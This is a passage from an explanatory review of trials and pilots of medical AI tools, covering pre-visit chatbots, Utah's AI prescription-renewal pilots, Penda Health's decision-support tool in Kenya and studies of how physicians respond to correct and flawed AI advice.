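The clinicians also had much more information. They could examine the patient, open the medical record and read AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the patient's typed answers. In Google's own account, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) consider the gap in practicality and cost unsurprising for this reason. A system that cannot press on a painful abdomen has to keep more diagnoses open and will tend to recommend more tests. AMIE's diagnoses were still rated about as highly as the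 clinicians', which is impressive under these conditions.

The study had no control group of patients who went to their appointments without talking to AMIE. In 16 of the 60 completed surveys, the clinician had not had a chance to read the transcript. Clinicians who had read it found it helpful for 75% of the visits they reported on, and thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did in 57%. These answers do not show whether patients received better care, and Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam accept that the study cannot support numerical claims about AMIE's benefits.

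### Supervision and selection

A physician watched every conversation through a shared screen. The physicians never had to stop a chat, but they had instructions to do so if the patient asked or if they saw a danger of harm to the patient or others, serious distress, or advice that could cause clinical harm.

The supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 conversations (0.97¹⁰⁰). The supervisors added a remark in three conversations. One remark asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Chatbots have also handled emergencies unevenly in triage tests.

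Every patient also spoke to the supervising doctor straight after the chat, so the doctor could correct bad information before the patient acted on it. The patients knew a doctor was watching, which may have made them more cooperative than someone typing alone at home.

Patient selection also made the task easier. Clinic staff had already identified people who needed emergency care, so the student with the sudden headache should never have reached AMIE. The researchers excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone whose record did not list English as their primary language. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer for screen-sharing, which ruled out people who had only a phone. Participants were also younger than the practice's usual urgent patients. People over 60 made more than half of the practice's urgent visits.

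Despite this careful selection, two people who had booked appointments for other reasons began a conversation and turned out to have a pregnancy-related or mental health problem. Such patients would be far more common among users of a chatbot open to the public. No participant went from the chat to emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE recognises a real patient who needs it.

Other systems have used similar supervision. The same paper describes Mo, a chatbot from the company Alan Health, whose replies a physician must rate within 15 minutes. Low rates of harm under such supervision reflect the chatbot and its supervisor together, and may not hold for the chatbot alone.

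### Randomised trials of chatbots before a visit

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, included a control group, which the AMIE study lacked. At two hospitals in western China, they randomly assigned 2,069 patients or their carers to use a chatbot called PreA alone, use it with staff help, or go straight to a specialist. PreA runs on a small OpenAI model. It asks about the illness over about nine turns, then writes a report with up to three possible diagnoses and the evidence for and against each. The specialist reads the report on the patient's phone, so it can't be copied directly into the medical notes.

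The table compares patients who used PreA alone with those who did not use it. The ratings are out of 5.

| Outcome | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Ease of communication, rated by patients | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Satisfaction, rated by patients | 3.99 | 3.41 |
| Value of the report for coordinating care, rated by specialists | 3.69 | 1.73 |

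Consultations were 28.7% shorter, and the results were about the same whether or not staff helped the patient. This is encouraging because the participants were more varied than AMIE's. They used phones, 15% had no more than a primary education, and more than a third earned under 2,000 yuan (roughly $300) a month. The study again excluded people with psychological disorders.

Patients spent three and a half minutes with PreA, which saved the specialist about 76 seconds per patient, or 65 after subtracting the extra time spent reading the report. Participating doctors saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar doctors outside the trial, but that comparison was not randomised, and doctors who volunteer for such a trial may already work differently. Waiting times were almost identical.

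The specialists' ratings exaggerate PreA's advantage because the report for the control group gave only the patient's age and sex, and almost any medical history would have been more useful. Patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have influenced their ratings but is less likely to explain the shorter consultations.

The trial provides little evidence on whether PreA's diagnoses were correct. Its possible diagnoses agreed with the specialist's notes in 66.7% of the cases examined, and clear disagreement was rare. In most of the remaining cases, the specialist had written nothing to compare them with. Independent raters gave PreA's diagnoses 4.49 out of 5 and the specialists' 2.49, but this comparison included blank notes and left out the cases in which the two disagreed. The specialists had also read PreA's report before writing their notes. Tao and colleagues did not follow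 patients to find out whether the diagnoses were correct or anyone's health improved.

The researchers tested whether training on messy real conversations would make the model less brittle. They recorded 515 consultations in Chinese clinics and used them to train a second version of PreA. With simulated patients, this version did much worse than the first. Its score for diagnosis fell from 4.67 to 2.47, and in 30% of cases it offered no diagnosis when one was needed. The recorded doctors were often rushed and left out recommended questions, and the model learned to do the same. Training on real consultations therefore helps only if the doctors in them follow good practice.

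An earlier randomised trial of 626 children reported larger time savings. According to Consultmed's *AI assistant slashes waiting times in a busy Shanghai children’s hospital* (2024), an AI tool questioned some of the parents and recommended initial tests before they saw a doctor. The median wait fell from 21.8 minutes to 8.8, and the median visit from 110 minutes to 40. Much of the saving probably came from doing the tests before the consultation rather than from better interviewing.

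A third trial should help separate the value of the facts a chatbot collects from the influence of its suggested diagnosis. *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics* (Chitla, Cui and Li, 2026) describes a registered experiment in China with two AI groups and a control group. In one AI group, the software also drafts a complete note with a diagnosis and treatment plan. The researchers plan to measure whether such drafts distort doctors' decisions.

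### Prescribing pilots in Utah

Utah lets companies test AI products under temporary exemptions from state rules. In January 2026, it allowed the company Doctronic to use a chatbot to renew prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the program covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines. The chatbot asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, then recommends a renewal or refers the patient to a physician. Renewing a prescription is easier than diagnosis because a clinician has already identified the illness and chosen the drug.

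In the first phase, a physician must approve every renewal. The state has published results from the first five months. This table is based on percentages reported in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

| Chatbot's recommendation | Physician's opinion | Requests per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Appropriate | 66 |
| Renew | More information needed | 6 |
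| Refer to a physician | Appropriate | 19 |
| Refer to a physician | Too cautious | 9 |

Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. The figure rises to 97% if approval by either of two physicians counts, but the second physician looked only at renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the figure. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, the reviewers agreed with the chatbot as often as they agreed with each other.

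This agreement is still limited evidence because the sample was small, the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal from the information the chatbot had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician might miss it too and approve the renewal. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that there had been no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit, because most outcomes would be measured in later phases. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a doctor must approve every prescription renewal, so its safety record covers only the chatbot's use under that supervision.

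According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians will check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then only a random sample of about 10%. Sampling can reveal a common fault, but it gives an individual patient little protection from a rare one. If 5 renewals in 1,000 were dangerous, a 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and even when it caught one, the patient might already have the drug.

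In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused, citing physicians' review of every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a good defence of the first phase, but it does not apply to the later ones.

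Utah has since allowed an AI system to issue initial prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, Becker's Hospital Review, 5 October 2026) reported that Nolla Health's acne service would start at $4.99 a month and have three stages of physician review. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the stages.

| Stage | Patients | Physician's role |
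|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them |
| 3 | Later patients | Reviews a sample each week |

The service is only for adults, does not treat severe acne and offers no oral drugs. It uses photographs of the face and structured medical information to choose from a list of approved treatments, so it cannot invent a treatment. These limits make a dangerous prescription much less likely, whatever the quality of the underlying model.

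Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. High agreement is easier when there are few treatments to choose from, and it does not show whether patients' skin improved or how many had side effects. Neither Nolla nor Doctronic appears to have published patient outcomes from Utah, and Nolla's pilot runs until October 2027.

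## Decision support for clinicians in working clinics

In decision support, a clinician interviews and examines the patient, and a model comments on the result. The clinician should catch the model's mistakes and use its comments to correct some of their own. The largest tests of this arrangement took place at Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years, work a fourth year as supervised interns, and then treat conditions ranging from infants' fevers to high blood pressure.

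### How AI Consult works

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's tool, AI Consult, which runs inside the electronic record where officers type their notes. The record has separate fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. Each time an officer finishes one and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with instructions that include a summary of Kenyan guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

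| Colour | Meaning | What the officer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell to click or ignore |
| Red | Possible danger to the patient | A pop-up to acknowledge before going on |

The officer makes every decision and can leave the plan unchanged even after a red alert.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. The AI tool showed a yellow alert about his fast heart rate with an instruction to check his heart, and she heard a murmur. A specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect.

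The model receives only what the officer types. If an officer saw the student with the sudden headache and wrote "headache since yesterday", the tool could flag that the note omits how fast the pain came on, but the officer would still have to ask the student.

Penda had to work out when alerts were useful. An earlier version required officers to click a button, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried checking the notes when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. The threshold for a red alert also mattered, because officers began to ignore alerts that appeared too often.

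### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool, and marked clinically meaningful errors.

The table covers visits from 1 March onwards. The error rates are approximate, calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

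| Part of care | Errors without the tool | Errors with it | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% |

The physicians still found a treatment error in about half of the visits where the officer had the tool. They often disagreed with each other about whether a visit contained an error (Fleiss' kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29), so the rates are uncertain. This disagreement cannot easily explain the difference between the groups, because the physicians did not know which group a visit belonged to.

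Treatment errors were less common when the last alert about treatment was green, but they were still frequent. The physicians found them in 68.1% of visits where that alert was red, 54.0% where it was yellow and 33.6% where it was green.

In the first month, officers with the tool made 16.7% fewer errors in history and examination and 13.8% fewer in choosing tests than officers without it. They also made 6.4% fewer diagnostic errors and 4.3% fewer treatment errors, but those two reductions could have been due to chance. Officers with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as officers without it. For the officers without the tool, the software logged alerts but did not show them.

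Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, discussed real cases in training sessions, and told officers how their record on red alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it. Officers with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts, which suggests that they were learning from it. Clinicians spent longer on each visit with the tool, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

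The physicians judged care from the officers' notes. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may come from recording care more fully. GPT-4.1's ratings of the same kind of notes showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that officers may have learned to write notes that a language model rates highly. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians.

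Patients reported no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, none of which involved harm caused by the tool's advice. Two patients died, and in both cases the model produced red alerts that might have helped. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose officer was in the group without the tool. The other was an infant with low oxygen, whose officer may never have seen the alerts because the tool did not yet display them reliably.

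### The randomised trial

A second study tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers across all 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and the main analysis included 9,347 of them. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the research.

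The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants called patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool. The direction changed probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, for example, 1,088 patients were in the group with the tool and 401 were in the group without it. If failures were more common at clinics like that, the raw comparison would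 make the tool look worse than it was. Michigan Public's statement that treatment failures fell by 23% is based on the adjusted odds ratio, although the actual number of failures was slightly higher with the tool.

The confidence interval shows how large a benefit the trial could have missed. The table assumes 20 failures per 1,000 patients without the tool.

| Odds ratio | Failures per 1,000 with the tool | Difference |
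|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (lower limit) | 11.1 | 8.9 fewer |
| 0.77 (best estimate) | 15.5 | 4.5 fewer |
| 1.08 (upper limit) | 21.6 | 1.6 more |

Agweyu and colleagues estimated the same difference with another statistical model and found five fewer failures per 1,000, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. This result is consistent with the tool preventing almost half of all failures or none, but a large increase in failures is unlikely.

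The trial was only big enough to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which was an optimistic expectation given the earlier study. If every failure resulted from a treatment error, and the tool prevented 12.7% of those errors, serious and trivial alike, failures would fall from 20 to about 17.5 per 1,000. That change is well inside the trial's confidence interval, so the two Penda studies do not contradict each other. Detecting a change that small would take roughly 20 times as many patients as detecting a fall to 1%. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference.

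The evidence on deaths and hospital visits is even weaker. Seventeen patients in the group without the tool and 14 in the group with it died or went to hospital, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool was safe but say the trial could not rule out rare harms.

### What changed in the trial and what did not

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits and gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of officers who had the tool. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for all three. But the specific decisions that the researchers could count did not improve significantly.

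| Decision | Without the tool | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct antibiotic treatment, including none, for patients with fever | 46% of 170 | 42% of 145 |
| Antimalarial drug given without a positive test | 24% of 29 | 20% of 30 |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure in adults | 5.5% of 2,783 | 4.7% of 2,799 |
| Malnutrition diagnosed in young children assessed for it | 36% of 120 | 38% of 130 |

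Some of these groups are small, and the tool may have improved decisions that the table leaves out. Still, the blood pressure comparison includes more than 5,000 adults and shows no sign of a gain. The tool lowered spending on antibiotics by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents.

The physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, neutral in 4.0%, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians thought the officer's choice was unjustified in 716 cases (71.6%). Because officers fully followed the advice in 195 cases, they did not fully follow it in at least 521 of those 716.

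The officers received no extra incentives to use the tool during the trial, although the earlier study had found clear improvements in diagnosis and treatment only after coaching and peer comparison began. The trial began four days after that study's rollout ended. If some officers in the control group had already used the tool, what they learned from it would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

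### Why better plans may not make patients healthier

Many people who visit a primary care clinic would recover whatever the clinician did. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* to explain why better reasoning may change outcomes very little. For example, prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold is an error, but the patient will usually feel better within two weeks anyway.

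Some benefits take longer than 14 days to appear. Treating high blood pressure, for example, prevents strokes years later. If Njeri had sent the baby home, his cold would probably have cleared up, and a follow-up call two weeks later might have recorded a success.

Patients' reports can also make poor care look better. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were more satisfied when they got the medicines they expected. A tool that stops unnecessary prescriptions could therefore improve care but increase the share of patients who go elsewhere.

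A less favourable explanation is that the plans look better to someone who only reads them than to someone who knows the patient. A study in Nigeria tested this.

### Two kinds of reviewer in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 660 visits to two clinics in Kano. A community health worker interviewed each patient and wrote a plan, then received comments from a language model and could revise it. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment, so the model's advice could not harm anyone. Later the physician rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

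The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%, and said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. The physicians saw much less improvement. They found an error in 64.2% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered that rate by 0.9 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Missing medicines became slightly less common (down 2.5 points from 38.3%), but the number of tests judged useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

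Academic doctors, who had only the written records, also reviewed the plans for 59 of the patients. The table shows, in percentage points, how the revisions changed the share of plans with each problem.

| Problem with the plan | Academic doctors reading the records | Physicians who had seen the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | −15.8 | −3.6 |
| Risk of short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 |
| Risk of long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 |

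All the academic doctors' figures are statistically significant, and none of the physicians' are. The disagreement seems to come mainly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whom the model often picked out. The academic doctors may have understood the long-term danger better, or the physicians may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep up the treatment. The researchers chose the 59 patients because their ratings of harm were high or had changed sharply, so the sample was not random. But the comparison shows that qualified reviewers can disagree about whether the same revisions are a large or a small improvement.

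Laboratory results, which do not depend on anyone's opinion of the plan, were not encouraging. After reading the model's comments, health workers ordered 27 more tests for anaemia and 15 more for urinary infection, and each set found one case. They also dropped 31 malaria tests. Thirty would have been negative, which is a real saving, but one would have been positive. In that case the model had advised confirming malaria before treatment, and the health worker removed the test by mistake.

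The model made almost four suggestions per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. GPT-5 classified the suggestions, and the physician's plan is an imperfect standard, but health workers were clearly poor at picking out the good suggestions. They followed a third of all suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer, only slightly more than the 53% expected if they had chosen at random.

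Abaluck and colleagues also checked whether the model had lacked information. They replaced the health worker's description of the patient with the physician's and asked the model for new comments. Its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's. Better information solved only a small part of the problem, much as better interviews recovered only part of the leading model's loss in Hx2Dx.

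### Use that fades during a shift

Clinicians can also stop consulting a tool. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports a four-week trial of SHAKED, a system built on several language models, in a busy emergency department. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had the system. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

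Doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and each extra hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor would open it by 28%. At that rate, a doctor with a 68% chance of using it at the start of a shift would have about a 36% chance four hours later. Doctors were more willing to use it for radiology consultations. The drop in use suggests that tired doctors may not use tools they have to open themselves, such as the first version of AI Consult. The study is weak evidence about whether SHAKED helps patients, because it was short and length of stay depends on much besides the doctor's decisions.

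### How doctors use good advice

Experiments with written cases can show more precisely what doctors do with advice, because the researchers know the right answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, an early example, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned physicians to diagnose cases with GPT-4 or with only their usual resources. Brodeur and colleagues later used these physicians' scores as a baseline for o1-preview. GPT-4 alone did much better than the physicians, but access to it raised their median score by only two points. A later trial by some of the same researchers, which tested decisions about what to do next for the patient, found a gain of seven points.

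More recent results mostly point to modest gains. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) reports a meta-analysis that found language models improved accuracy by a small but real amount. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports a clinical trial in which certified diagnostic software saved doctors time but did not make their diagnoses more accurate.

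Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found a larger gain. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw the answer from a system called CORA, with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

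Whether a physician followed the advice depended heavily on whether the cited passages seemed to support it.

| Situation | A citation seemed to support the advice | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

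Checking citations is sensible, because CORA was right far more often when a citation supported its answer. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported the answer. A physician already persuaded by an answer may be more likely to think the citation supports it, so the table does not prove that the citations changed physicians' minds.

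### How doctors use wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI each diagnosed six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which about 70% did. One group received correct suggestions, and the other received some with serious errors planted in them.

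Patel, in a newsletter on healthcare innovation, reports that the flawed advice contained errors in three of the six cases, and that physicians scored an average of 73.3% with flawed advice and 84.9% with correct advice. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, physicians scored about 23 points lower on those cases, on average. With flawed advice, their first diagnosis was also right less often, by 18.3 percentage points.

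Training and a free choice to consult the model were evidently not enough to protect these physicians from flawed advice. But both groups had AI advice, so the trial cannot show how much worse physicians did with flawed advice than they would have done with none. Part of the gap between the groups must come from correct suggestions helping the other group.

Half of the cases in this experiment had flawed advice, far more than clinicians are likely to meet with a good tool. At Penda, the reviewers judged 42 of 1,000 red alerts even slightly unsafe or inappropriate. With so few bad alerts, officers there probably made many more mistakes by disregarding good advice than by following bad advice.
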